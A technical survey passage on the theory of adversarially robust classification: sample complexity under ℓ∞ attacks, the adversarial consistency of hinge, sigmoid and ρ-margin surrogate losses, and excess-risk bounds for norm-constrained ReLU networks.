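*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) seems to show the opposite. In its model the two labels are equally likely, and an input with label $y$ is $y\theta$ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The vector $\theta$ has length about $\sqrt d$, and $\sigma$ is a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$. Without an attack, one training example is enough for an error of at most 1%. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $\varepsilon$, no algorithm does much better than guessing unless the number of training examples $n$ is at least of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$. A sample of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is enough for radii between $d^{-1/4}/4$ and $1/4$.

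The formula for linear scores explains the difference. Let the weights $w$ be the average of $y_ix_i$ over the sample, which is $\theta$ plus noise. In the ordinary margin $y\,w\cdot x$, the noise in different coordinates largely cancels. But the attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where the noise adds up. If $d=1{,}000{,}000$, $\sigma=10$, $\varepsilon=0.2$ and each coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the average ordinary margin is about 1,000,000 for any sample size.

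| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Share of the average margin removed by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 160% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 81% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 23% |
| No limit | 1.0 | 20% |

When the classifier is trained on one example, its average margin without an attack is about ten standard deviations above zero, but the attack makes nearly every prediction wrong. Training on four examples brings the error under attack below 0.1%. These sample sizes are small, but the number of examples needed grows with the dimension.

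The lower bound covers all algorithms, including non-linear ones. After $n$ examples, the learner's best estimate of $\theta$ is a shrunken sample mean. If every coordinate of this estimate is at most $\varepsilon$ in size, the adversary can subtract it from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. The two classes then look the same to the learner. The adversary can compute this shift from the training sample without knowing the classifier.

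The separation depends on the data and the classifier as well as the dimension. In a second model of Schmidt and colleagues, every clean coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need many more examples under attack, but rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any attack with $\varepsilon<1$, and one example is then enough. In their 2018 experiments, a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that the extra examples need not have labels in the Gaussian model, where one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones produce an accurate and robust classifier.

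### All distributions or one

Hanneke and Shaeiri ask how many examples are enough for every distribution, and Schmidt and colleagues ask the same for a learner that knows the data follow their model. The answers below are for linear classifiers at a fixed accuracy and attack radius, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| Data | Without an attack | Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|
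| Worst distribution | $d$ | $d$ |
| Gaussian model | 1 | $\sqrt d$ |

Some distributions need about $d$ examples even without an attack, and an attack does not increase this worst case. The Gaussian model needs far fewer examples without an attack, so an attack can increase the number it needs without exceeding the worst case. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives another example, with well-separated classes, in which linear classifiers need more examples under attack.

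How many more examples robust classification needs on a given distribution depends on how close the attack can bring the classes. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) find that, for Gaussian classes with any covariance, the best possible excess over the adversarial Bayes risk is of order $e^{-r^2/8}\,d/n$, up to lower-order factors. Here $r$ is the distance between the class means, in units of the noise, after the adversary has moved them as close together as it can. The rate in $n$ is the same with and without an attack. But if the attack lowers $r$ from 6 to 4, the factor $e^{-r^2/8}$ becomes about 12 times larger, and reaching the same excess risk takes about 12 times as many examples.

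### Networks trained with the hinge loss

The worst-case theorem applies to votes, while adversarial training usually produces a single network. The counterexample with $V=1$ shows that a guarantee for the vote need not hold for its members, but it does not show that real networks fail this way. The VC dimension of a large network is also typically at least on the order of its number of weights, so the bound is vacuous for a network with millions of weights trained on 60,000 images.

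The proof for the realizable case needs only a fixed rule that outputs a member of the class with no errors under attack on the examples it receives, so the rule need not minimise the 0-1 loss. For linear scores, minimising the hinge loss under attack is such a rule whenever a robust linear classifier exists, because scaling up that classifier's weights raises every adversarial margin to at least 1 and brings the loss to zero. This minimisation is a convex problem, so each minimiser is practical to compute.

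Training may stop before a network reaches zero error under attack, and confirming that it has reached zero is NP-hard in general. In the agnostic case, the proof requires a classifier that makes the fewest possible errors under attack, and a network with the smallest hinge loss may make more. The theorems give the number of calls to the minimiser but not how much computation each call takes. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting over approximately trained networks would improve robust generalisation or reduce robust overfitting.

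Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound on sample size covers every learning algorithm, so it applies to hinge-trained networks, but only on data from their Gaussian model. They suggested in 2018 that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. The bound does not establish this, because photographs do not follow the Gaussian model.

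## When a small margin loss under attack means few errors under attack

An adversarial hinge risk close to zero guarantees few errors under attack, but the hinge risk can't always get close to zero. In the earlier two-point example, with 60% of inputs at 0, 40% at 1 and an attack radius of 0.6, the lowest possible hinge risk is 0.8. A classifier with a hinge risk of 0.81 is then almost optimal, but this guarantees only that its error under attack is at most 0.81. The best possible error is 0.4. For a stronger guarantee, we need to bound the excess error by the excess surrogate risk, each measured against the lowest value that any function can achieve.

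This section follows Frank's convention of counting a score of exactly zero as a prediction of $-1$. If a zero score counted as an error for both labels, as before, the constant score 0 would be a counterexample even to the result for data without an attack.

### The hinge loss without an attack

Fix an input and let $\eta$ be the probability that its label is $+1$. The expected loss of a score $s$ at that input is the conditional risk

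$$C_\phi(\eta,s)=\eta\,\phi(s)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-s),$$

and $C^*_\phi(\eta)$ is its lowest value over all $s$. For the hinge loss and $s$ between $-1$ and $1$, the conditional risk is $1-(2\eta-1)s$. It is lowest at $s=1$ or $s=-1$, where it equals $1-|2\eta-1|$, and scores outside this range do no better. A score that predicts the less likely label has a conditional risk of at least 1, so its excess is at least $|2\eta-1|$. Predicting the less likely label also raises the probability of an error by exactly $|2\eta-1|$. Averaging over the inputs gives

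$$R(f)-R^*\ \le\ R_{\text{hinge}}(f)-R^*_{\text{hinge}}.$$

If 80% of the labels at an input are $+1$, the best score is 1, with a conditional hinge risk of 0.4. A score of $-0.1$ has a conditional hinge risk of 1.06, an excess of 0.66, and its excess error is 0.6. Frank credits the general theorem behind this bound to Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006). The bound is weaker for curved convex losses such as the logistic loss, because the excess error can be of the order of the square root of the excess surrogate risk.

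The argument relies on each input having a single score. If the margin is $s$ for one label, it is $-s$ for the other, so the classifier gets at least one of the two labels right. But an adversary can move the input to one place if its label is $+1$ and to another if its label is $-1$, so both margins can be negative.

### Two classes on one ball

Let the two labels be equally likely, and let the inputs of both classes be uniform on the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the origin. Each label then has conditional probability $\eta=1/2$ at every input. No classifier has error below 1/2, and a constant score attains 1/2 even under attack. The lowest adversarial hinge risk is 1, because the conditional hinge risk is at least 1 at every input and the constant score 0 attains it.

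Let $f_n$ be the score that equals $-1/n$ at the centre of the ball and $1/n$ everywhere else. Every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the centre, so the adversary can move each input labelled $+1$ to the centre and leave the inputs labelled $-1$ where they are. All the adversarial margins are then $-1/n$.

| Score | Error under attack | Adversarial hinge risk | Adversarial ρ-margin risk, ρ ≤ 1 |
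|---|---|---|---|
| $f_{10}$ | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| $f_{1000}$ | 1 | 1.001 | 1 |
| Constant $-1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lowest possible | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

As $n$ grows, the hinge risk of $f_n$ falls to its minimum, but an attack still succeeds on every input. The ρ-margin risk stays 0.5 above its minimum, so a learner that brings it close to that minimum cannot end up with these scores. Frank and Niles-Weed adapt the construction from Meunier and colleagues (2022) in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*.

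Linear scores fail in the same way, so the failure does not depend on the artificial-looking jump at a single point. For $f(x)=w\cdot x$ on the same ball, $|w\cdot x|$ is at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, so the adversary can move every input to the decision boundary or across it, whatever its label. The error under attack is therefore 1 for every nonzero $w$. The adversarial hinge risk is $1+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, which approaches its minimum of 1 as the weights shrink to zero.

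### A criterion for all distributions

A loss is adversarially consistent if, for every distribution, scores that approach its lowest risk under attack also approach the lowest error under attack. Frank and Niles-Weed consider continuous, non-negative losses that never increase with the margin and go to zero for large margins. They prove that such a loss is adversarially consistent exactly when

$$C^*_\phi(1/2)<\phi(0).$$

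To check this, we look for a score $s$ at which the average of $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(-s)$ is lower than the loss at margin 0.

| Loss | Value at margin 0 | Lowest average of $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(-s)$ | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logistic, $\ln(1+e^{-t})$ | 0.69 | 0.69 | No |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{t})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1, $1/(1+e^{t-1})$ | 0.73 | 0.5 | Yes |
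| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

All five losses are consistent without an attack. Every convex loss fails the test under attack, because 0 is the midpoint of $s$ and $-s$ and convexity therefore gives

$$\phi(0)\ \le\ \tfrac12\phi(s)+\tfrac12\phi(-s).$$

Meunier and colleagues proved in 2022 that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. They also conjectured that a family of shifted losses, including the shifted sigmoid, is consistent, and the criterion confirms this. Non-convexity alone is not enough, since the ordinary sigmoid is non-convex but not consistent.

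The ball example shows why the criterion is necessary. If $C^*_\phi(1/2)=\phi(0)$, then $\phi(0)$ is the lowest adversarial surrogate risk on the ball. The risk of $f_n$ is $\phi(-1/n)$, which converges to $\phi(0)$.

The proof that the criterion is sufficient treats an attack as a shift of the data distribution. For some shifted distribution $Q$, the minimum ordinary surrogate risk equals the minimum adversarial surrogate risk. If a sequence of scores minimises the adversarial surrogate risk, its ordinary surrogate risk on $Q$ must also approach the minimum, and the loss at the point where $Q$ places an input must approach the worst loss in that input's attack set.

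If the criterion holds, scores near zero have a conditional risk well above the minimum, whatever the label probability. For the ρ-margin loss, the gap is at least 1/4 for any score between $-\rho/2$ and $\rho/2$. Such scores must therefore become rare on $Q$, so where the classifier is right on $Q$, its margin is usually well above zero. Any other attack that made it wrong there would raise the loss by a fixed amount, which can happen only for a vanishing fraction of inputs. $Q$ therefore becomes a worst-case attack for the errors too, and consistency without an attack completes the proof. With the hinge loss on the ball, by contrast, moving from a margin of $1/n$ to one of $-1/n$ raises the loss by only $2/n$.

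### The ρ-margin loss converts with constant 1

For the ρ-margin loss, the excess risks satisfy a simple inequality. For every distribution, every attack radius and every $\rho>0$,

$$R_\varepsilon(f)-R^*_\varepsilon\ \le\ R_{\phi_\rho,\varepsilon}(f)-R^*_{\phi_\rho,\varepsilon},$$

where $R^*_{\phi_\rho,\varepsilon}$ is the lowest adversarial ρ-margin risk of any function.

Since $R_\varepsilon(f)\le R_{\phi_\rho,\varepsilon}(f)$ for every $f$, $R^*_\varepsilon\le R^*_{\phi_\rho,\varepsilon}$. For the reverse inequality, let an adversarial Bayes classifier have score $\rho$ where it predicts $+1$ and $-\rho$ where it predicts $-1$. Its ρ-margin loss under attack is 1 on the inputs where an attack succeeds and 0 on the others, so its adversarial ρ-margin risk is $R^*_\varepsilon$. The two minima are therefore equal, and subtracting them from both sides of the first inequality gives the result.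 Frank and Niles-Weed prove the equality of the minima by duality. Liu and colleagues use a conversion lemma of this kind to turn bounds on surrogate risk into bounds on errors.

For other losses that meet the criterion, Frank proves a linear bound with the constant

$$\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(1/2)}.$$

This constant is about 11 for the sigmoid shifted by 1 and about 105 for the sigmoid shifted by 0.1, which barely meets the criterion. For the ρ-margin loss it would be 5.2, about five times the constant in the direct proof, so the general constant is probably not the best possible.

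### The hinge loss gives at most twice the best error

The hinge loss has no bound of this kind for all distributions, but the same argument limits the damage. Give an adversarial Bayes classifier the scores $1$ and $-1$. Its hinge loss under attack is 2 where an attack succeeds and 0 elsewhere, so the lowest adversarial hinge risk is at most $2R^*_\varepsilon$. For any score $f$ whose adversarial hinge risk is $\Delta$ above the minimum, it follows that

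$$R_\varepsilon(f)\ \le\ R_{\text{hinge},\varepsilon}(f)\ \le\ 2R^*_\varepsilon+\Delta.$$

On the ball, the error of $f_n$ is 1 and the best error is 1/2, so the factor of two cannot be improved.

Suppose that only 10% of the data lie on such a ball and the other 90% form two clusters too far apart for any attack to confuse. The best error under attack is then 5%, but a sequence of scores can drive the hinge risk to its minimum and still have an error of 10%. Inconsistency therefore matters more when more inputs are contested. If $R^*_\varepsilon=0$, the bound becomes $R_\varepsilon(f)\le\Delta$, so the hinge loss is consistent whenever some classifier withstands every attack. Frank proves this case for every loss with $\phi(0)>0$, with the constant $1/\phi(0)$ in the bound.

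### Uniqueness up to degeneracy

For data with a density, the hinge loss is adversarially consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the regions where two adversarial Bayes classifiers predict $+1$. Frank calls the two classifiers equivalent up to degeneracy if every region $A$ that contains $A_1\cap A_2$ and lies inside $A_1\cup A_2$ also gives an adversarial Bayes classifier. Uniqueness up to degeneracy means that any two adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

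Suppose the inputs labelled $-1$ are spread evenly between $-2$ and $-1$ on the real line, the inputs labelled $+1$ are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the attack radius is 0.5. No attack reaches the strip between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, so a classifier with zero error under attack can label the strip $-1$, $+1$ or in alternating intervals of both without changing that error. There are therefore infinitely many adversarial Bayes classifiers, but they differ only where the labels don't affect the error under attack.

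On the ball, colouring everything red is optimal, and so is colouring everything blue, but these two classifiers are not equivalent. They disagree everywhere, and mixing them is harmful. Adding a single red spot at the centre of a blue plane raises the error from 1/2 to 1, because the adversary can move every blue input onto that spot.

Such mixtures matter because the hinge loss is convex. An adversarial Bayes classifier with scores $1$ and $-1$ has an adversarial hinge risk of $2R^*_\varepsilon$. This is the lowest possible value, since the conditional hinge risk is at least twice the conditional error on the worst shifted distribution. The adversarial hinge risk is convex in the score, so the average of two such classifiers' scores is also optimal. This average is zero wherever the classifiers disagree. Replacing the zeros by $1/n$ and $-1/n$ in any pattern raises the hinge risk by at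 most $1/n$. The hinge loss can therefore be consistent only if every pattern on the region where the classifiers disagree gives an adversarial Bayes classifier, which is the definition of uniqueness up to degeneracy.

An optimal attack shifts the data distribution so that its ordinary Bayes risk is as high as possible. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if and only if, under some optimal attack, inputs for which both labels are equally likely have total probability zero.

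Clean labels don't guarantee this. Let the inputs labelled $-1$ be uniform between 0 and 1, the inputs labelled $+1$ be uniform between 1 and 2, and the attack radius be 0.5. The original labels contain no noise, but the adversary can shift both classes onto the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, where both labels are equally likely at every point. Uniqueness then fails, and the hinge loss is not consistent.

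Whether the hinge loss is consistent depends on the attack radius $\varepsilon$. Suppose two equally likely Gaussian classes have means $-1$ and $1$ and standard deviation 1.5. For $\varepsilon<1$, the optimal attack moves each class towards the other by $\varepsilon$, the means stay in order, and the hinge loss is consistent. At $\varepsilon=1$ the shifted classes coincide and consistency fails. It also fails at every larger radius, but no classifier can do better than guessing there.

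All these results concern two classes. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) point out in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* that even the strictly convex cross-entropy loss may have several optimal robust classifiers, because the risk does not depend on predictions at points the attack cannot reach. They suggest that problems with more than two classes would need a notion of uniqueness similar to Frank's.

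### How fast the error falls with the hinge risk

Consistency says nothing about speed. Frank gives a linear rate if an optimal attack leaves no label close to a coin flip. Let $\eta^*$ be the label probability after such an attack on the surrogate loss, and suppose that $|\eta^*-1/2|\ge\xi$ at almost every attacked input, for some $\xi>0$. For the hinge loss, the bound is then

$$R_\varepsilon(f)-R^*_\varepsilon\ \le\ \frac{3+\sqrt5}{4\,\xi}\,\bigl(R_{\text{hinge},\varepsilon}(f)-R^*_{\text{hinge},\varepsilon}\bigr).$$

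The proof compares the point where the optimal attack places an input with the other points in the attack set. If the classifier is wrong at that point, or right throughout the attack set, the bound for data without an attack applies. Otherwise, the classifier is right at that point but wrong elsewhere in the set. If the margin at that point is large, the loss must rise substantially between there and a misclassified point, and this rise is part of the excess hinge risk. If the margin is small, the conditional risk is close to 1, well above the minimum, which is at most $1-2\xi$. Choosing the cut-off between large and small margins to minimise the constant gives the factor $(3+\sqrt5)/2$.

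In one of Frank's examples, inputs are spread evenly over two intervals separated by a gap of at least $2\varepsilon$, with 25% positive labels in one interval and 75% in the other. The adversary gains nothing against the best classifier, so $\xi=0.25$ and the constant is 5.2. In the two-point example with 60% of inputs at 0, the optimal attack moves every input to 0.5, where 40% of the labels are $+1$, so $\xi=0.1$ and the constant is 13.

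In the two-point example, that constant must be at least 3. Let the score be $-1/n$ at 0.5 and $1/n$ everywhere else. Attacks succeed on all inputs, so the excess error is 0.6. The hinge risk is $1+1/n$, which exceeds its minimum of 0.8 by $0.2+1/n$. As $n$ grows, the ratio of excess error to excess hinge risk approaches 3. Frank leaves the best constant open.

For distributions on which some attacked labels come arbitrarily close to a coin flip, Frank proves a weaker bound. Let $H(z)$ be the probability that $|\eta^*-1/2|\le z$, or, if that function of $z$ is not concave, the smallest concave function above it. If the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy and the excess hinge risk $\Delta$ is small, then

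$$R_\varepsilon(f)-R^*_\varepsilon\ \le\ \Delta+6\sqrt{2e\,H(\Delta/6)\,\ln\frac{1}{2H(\Delta/6)}}.$$

In the Gaussian example, $H(z)$ is roughly proportional to $z$ near zero, so the bound falls like $\sqrt{\Delta\ln(1/\Delta)}$. When the shifted means are closer together, more points have label probabilities near 1/2 and $H$ is larger. The table shows how small $\Delta$ must be before the bound drops below 1, calculated from the slope of $H$ at zero.

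| Attack radius ε | Lowest error under attack | Excess hinge risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.0002 |
| 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.00002 |
| 1 or more | 0.5 | No value is enough |

Estimating a risk to within 0.001 takes about a million random examples, so the bound $2R^*_\varepsilon+\Delta$ is more informative than Frank's bound for practical sample sizes. Frank's bound matters because it goes to zero and shows what controls the rate. The factor of 6 comes from the method of proof.

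### Calibration and restricted classes

So far we have taken the minimum over all functions, but a learner trains linear scores or networks of a fixed size. If we measure both excess risks against the best member of the trained class $\mathcal F$, the corresponding property is called $\mathcal H$-consistency, after the usual letter for the class.

Without an attack, the standard way to prove that a loss is consistent is to show that it is calibrated. A loss is calibrated if, at each input and for each label probability, the conditional error is close to its minimum whenever the conditional surrogate risk is close to its minimum. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama applied this approach to linear classifiers under attack in 2020. They showed that convex losses are not calibrated, proposed non-convex losses that are, and concluded that the non-convex losses are consistent.

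Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) showed in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* that this conclusion does not follow. Calibration is a condition on each input separately, but the loss under attack depends on the score at all nearby points. In the two-point example, the lowest conditional error is zero at both points, because some function withstands every attack on the inputs at 0 and another withstands every attack on those at 1. No single function does both, and the lowest overall error is 0.4. The minimisability gap is the difference between the lowest overall risk and the average of the lowest conditional risks. Without an attack and without restrictions on the class of functions, the gap is zero for the 0-1 loss and the usual margin losses, and calibration then implies consistency.

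According to the abstract of the same paper, no continuous surrogate loss is consistent under attack without assumptions on the distribution. This claim is too broad for the class of all functions, because the ρ-margin loss is continuous and its conversion bound holds without such assumptions.

*A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) corrected two further points. Bao and colleagues had taken the lowest conditional risk over all inputs together rather than at each input separately. They had also counted an error whenever the margin was at most $\varepsilon$, which matches the adversarial 0-1 loss for linear scores with weights of norm 1 but not for general functions. With the corrected definition, convex losses are still not calibrated for linear scores, networks with one hidden layer or the class of all functions, whether or not the loss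 includes the worst case over the attack set.

Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, replaces these limiting statements with inequalities that hold for every score in the class. For linear scores $w\cdot x+b$ with limits on the weights and $|b|\le B$, the bound for the ρ-margin loss is

$$R_\varepsilon(f)-R_{\mathcal F}\ \le\ \frac{\rho}{\min(B,\rho)}\Bigl(R_{\phi_\rho,\varepsilon}(f)-\inf_{g\in\mathcal F}R_{\phi_\rho,\varepsilon}(g)+M_\rho\Bigr),$$

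where $R_{\mathcal F}$ is the lowest adversarial classification risk in the class and $M_\rho$ is the minimisability gap of the ρ-margin loss.

The bias term matters because a constant score of size $B$ keeps its full margin under any attack. If $B\ge\rho$, a correct constant prediction can bring the loss at any input down to 0, and the constant in the bound is 1. If $B=0.2$ and $\rho=1$, the margin guaranteed at every input is 0.2. The loss then falls by only 0.2 between a wrong prediction and the best correct one, so the constant in the bound is 5.

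The gap $M_\rho$ can be large even when the constant is 1. Suppose that 60% of inputs are at 0.1 with label $+1$ and 40% are at 1 with label $-1$. Let $\varepsilon=0.05$, $|w|\le1$, $B=2$ and $\rho=1$. The score $0.55-x$ has an adversarial margin of at least 0.4 on every input, so it makes no errors under attack, and its ρ-margin risk is 0.6. The constant score 1 gets 40% of the inputs wrong, but its ρ-margin risk is only 0.4, which is the lowest in the class. Minimising the ρ-margin risk exactly can therefore give a classifier with 40% errors, even though another classifier in the class makes none.

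The gap in this example is 0.4, so Zhong's bound is exact. With $\rho=0.4$, the score $0.55-x$ has a ρ-margin risk of zero and the problem disappears, but the complexity term in the generalisation bound is larger. The example does not contradict the bound with constant 1 for all functions, because a function outside the class has a ρ-margin risk of zero.

Suppose the class contains the zero function and, for at least one input, contains both a score that is positive throughout the attack set and one that is negative throughout it. Zhong proves that, for convex losses and the sigmoid, any bound on the excess error that depends only on the excess surrogate risk and holds for all distributions must allow an excess error of 1/2 even when the excess surrogate risk is zero.

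If the original label probabilities all differ from 1/2 by at least $\xi$, the hinge loss has a bound with the constant $(1+2\xi)/(4\xi\min(B,1))$, which again includes the minimisability gap. In the two-point example the original labels have no noise, so $\xi=1/2$ and the constant is 1 for $B\ge1$, but the gap is 0.8, which makes the bound useless. The gap reflects the difficulty that the attack creates. Frank's condition concerns the labels after the attack, so it needs no gap term, but it is harder to verify.

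### Consistency against ease of training

An adversarially consistent loss cannot be convex, which makes it harder to optimise. The hinge loss is convex and can still lead to an optimal classifier on the ball. Suppose we train a linear score $w\cdot x+b$ on a sample from the ball. For every input, the adversarial margin is at most $b$ if the label is $+1$ and at most $-b$ if it is $-1$. Setting $w=0$ attains both limits. Unless the labels are exactly balanced, the score with the lowest hinge loss on the sample is therefore a constant that predicts the more common label. This classifier has an error of 1/2 under attack, which is optimal.

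Training has to come very close to the minimum loss, though. With 10,000 examples, the lowest average hinge loss is typically about 0.992, while a classifier that fails on every input but has scores close to zero has an average loss of about 1. Training that stops 0.01 above the minimum may therefore return a classifier that fails on every input.

The ρ-margin loss separates the good and bad classifiers by 0.5, but gradient descent may not find the good ones. Training commonly starts with small nonzero weights and $b=0$, which make every adversarial margin on the ball negative. The ρ-margin loss has zero gradient there, so gradient descent never changes the parameters. The shifted sigmoid is also consistent and has a nonzero gradient everywhere. It is still non-convex, and its slope becomes very small at strongly negative margins. With a shift of 1, the slope at margin $-5$ is about 1/80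 of the slope at margin 0.

The hinge loss has less of an advantage for deep networks, since the training problem is non-convex with either loss. But it still provides a gradient on every input that the classifier gets wrong under attack.

There is little experimental evidence on which of these effects matters more. Zhong uses simulated data to check whether the bounds are tight, but with a fixed classifier, $-5x$, and no training. Zhong also reports experiments from 2023 with networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN using smooth multi-class adversarial losses, which have their own $\mathcal H$-consistency bounds. These networks were more accurate, both with and without an attack, than those trained with TRADES, a widely used method of adversarial training. This suggests that a loss designed for consistency need not be hard to train with, but the experiments did not compare the hinge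 and ρ-margin losses.

A learner can also train with the hinge loss and then compute the average ρ-margin loss under attack on separate data, because the ρ-margin conversion bound holds for any score, however the learner found it. For the bad scores on the ball, this average is 1, which shows a failure that is not apparent from their hinge loss of 1.001. For a deep network, this average is only as reliable as the attack used to compute it.

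## Excess risk of adversarially trained networks

The generalisation bounds for networks compare the risk on new data with the risk on the training sample. They do not show how close a trained network comes to the best robust classifier, which may not be a network of the chosen size. *Nonasymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023) bounds this distance. Its benchmark includes smooth functions that networks of the chosen size can only approximate, so the bound adds an approximation error to the generalisation gap.

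### The training problem and the benchmark

The inputs lie in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$, the attack is $\ell_\infty$, and attacked inputs stay in the cube. The loss can be any continuous function with a finite Lipschitz constant in the score, such as the hinge or the ρ-margin loss.

The smooth functions form a Hölder class $\mathcal H$ with smoothness $\beta\ge1$. For $\beta=1$, its members have values between $-1$ and $1$ and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For $\beta=2$, their partial derivatives must also lie between $-1$ and $1$ and have Lipschitz constants of at most 1. Larger values of $\beta$ restrict higher derivatives in the same way.

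The learner trains ReLU networks of width $m$ and depth $L$. A layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one of its neurons. In all but the last layer, this sum includes the constant term, and the norm is set to 1 if it would otherwise be smaller. The class $\mathcal N_K$ contains the networks whose layer norms have a product of at most $K$, so every network in it has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$.

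Let $\hat f$ be the network in $\mathcal N_K$ with the lowest average loss under attack on the training sample. Liu and colleagues bound

$$\mathcal E=R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(\hat f)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal H\cup\mathcal N_K}R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f).$$

The benchmark includes the networks because $K$ will grow with the sample size. A large $K$ allows functions steeper than any in $\mathcal H$, and one of them may have a lower risk. If the benchmark were $\mathcal H$ alone, the excess risk could be negative.

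### Three sources of error

Let $f^*$ be the best function in $\mathcal H$ under attack, and write $\widehat R_{\phi,\varepsilon}$ for the average loss under attack on the sample. Then

$$R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(\hat f)-R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f^*)=\bigl[R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(\hat f)-\widehat R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(\hat f)\bigr]+\bigl[\widehat R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(\hat f)-\widehat R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f^*)\bigr]+\bigl[\widehat R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f^*)-R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f^*)\bigr].$$

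The first bracket is the robust generalisation gap of the trained network, measured with the surrogate loss.

The second bracket contains the approximation error. Let $\bar f$ be a network in $\mathcal N_K$ that is close to $f^*$ throughout the cube. Training found the lowest loss in the class, so $\hat f$ has a training loss no higher than that of $\bar f$. The second bracket is therefore at most

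$$\widehat R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(\bar f)-\widehat R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f^*)\ \le\ \mathrm{Lip}(\phi)\,\sup_x|\bar f(x)-f^*(x)|.$$

The attack adds nothing to this error, because $\bar f$ and $f^*$ are close at every point the adversary can reach. If training stops at a loss $\Delta$ above the minimum, the bound grows by $\Delta$.

The third bracket is the sampling error for $f^*$. Liu and colleagues bound it for all functions in $\mathcal H$ at once, which gives the order $n^{-\min(1/2,\,\beta/d)}$, up to a logarithmic factor. They need a bound only for $f^*$, which does not depend on the sample, so its average loss over $n$ independent examples is typically within about $1/\sqrt n$ of its expected loss. Both bounds give the same final rate, because the approximation error is larger.

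If the best function in the benchmark is a network $f_0$ rather than $f^*$, the approximation error disappears. The excess risk is then at most the generalisation gap of $\hat f$ plus the sampling error for $f_0$.

### The generalisation gap

For the first bracket, Liu and colleagues use the grid argument of Mustafa and colleagues with a spacing of $\varepsilon/n$. The grid error is then at most $\mathrm{Lip}(\phi)K\varepsilon/n$ for any network in $\mathcal N_K$. The grid has about $n$ points per coordinate at every attack radius, so the logarithm of its size is about $d\log n$.

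To count the networks, they use the pseudo-dimension, an extension of the VC dimension to functions with real values. For ReLU networks it is at most of order $m^2L^2\log(m^2L)$. Up to constants and logarithms, the result is

$$R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(\hat f)-\widehat R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(\hat f)\ \lesssim\ \frac{K\varepsilon}{n}+\frac{mL}{\sqrt n}.$$

Unlike most of the covering bounds, this one depends on the network's size rather than on a product of norms. The Lipschitz limit $K$ appears only in the error of the grid.

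Liu and colleagues state the theorem without specifying whether the bound holds in expectation or with high probability. Their symmetrisation step needs an average over training samples, so the bound should hold for the expected excess risk, or with high probability after adding a confidence term of order $1/\sqrt n$. The proof also needs bounded scores, which can be ensured by truncating the network's output at a fixed magnitude.

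### Choosing the Lipschitz limit

For the approximation error, Liu and colleagues use a theorem that Jiao, Wang and Yang proved in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks* (2022). If the network is deep enough and its width is at least of order $K^{(2d+\beta)/(2d+2)}$, then some network in $\mathcal N_K$ lies within about

$$K^{-\beta/(d+1)}$$

of any given function in $\mathcal H$, up to logarithms. For $d=10$ and $\beta=2$, halving this error takes a value of $K$ about 45 times larger. A wider network with the same $K$ cannot avoid the problem entirely, because *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks* also gives a lower limit on the error that does not depend on the width.

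A larger $K$ thus reduces the approximation error but requires a wider network, which increases the generalisation gap. At the smallest permitted width, the two errors are equal when

$$K^{(2d+\beta)/(2d+2)}\,n^{-1/2}=K^{-\beta/(d+1)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad K=n^{(d+1)/(2d+3\beta)}.$$

Substituting this $K$ gives the main theorem. Up to constants and logarithms,

$$\mathcal E\ \lesssim\ n^{-\beta/(2d+3\beta)}+\varepsilon\,n^{-(d+3\beta-1)/(2d+3\beta)}.$$

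The second term is the grid error $K\varepsilon/n$.

### The rate in numbers

If we set $d=10$, $\beta=2$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$ and ignore constants and logarithms, the balance gives $K\approx350$ and a width of about 350. The first term is then $n^{-1/13}\approx0.35$ and the second is about $0.00035\,\varepsilon$. The table shows both terms for other dimensions and degrees of smoothness at the same sample size.

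| Dimension $d$ | Smoothness $\beta$ | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.00003 ε |
| 10 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.0007 ε |
| 10 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.00035 ε |
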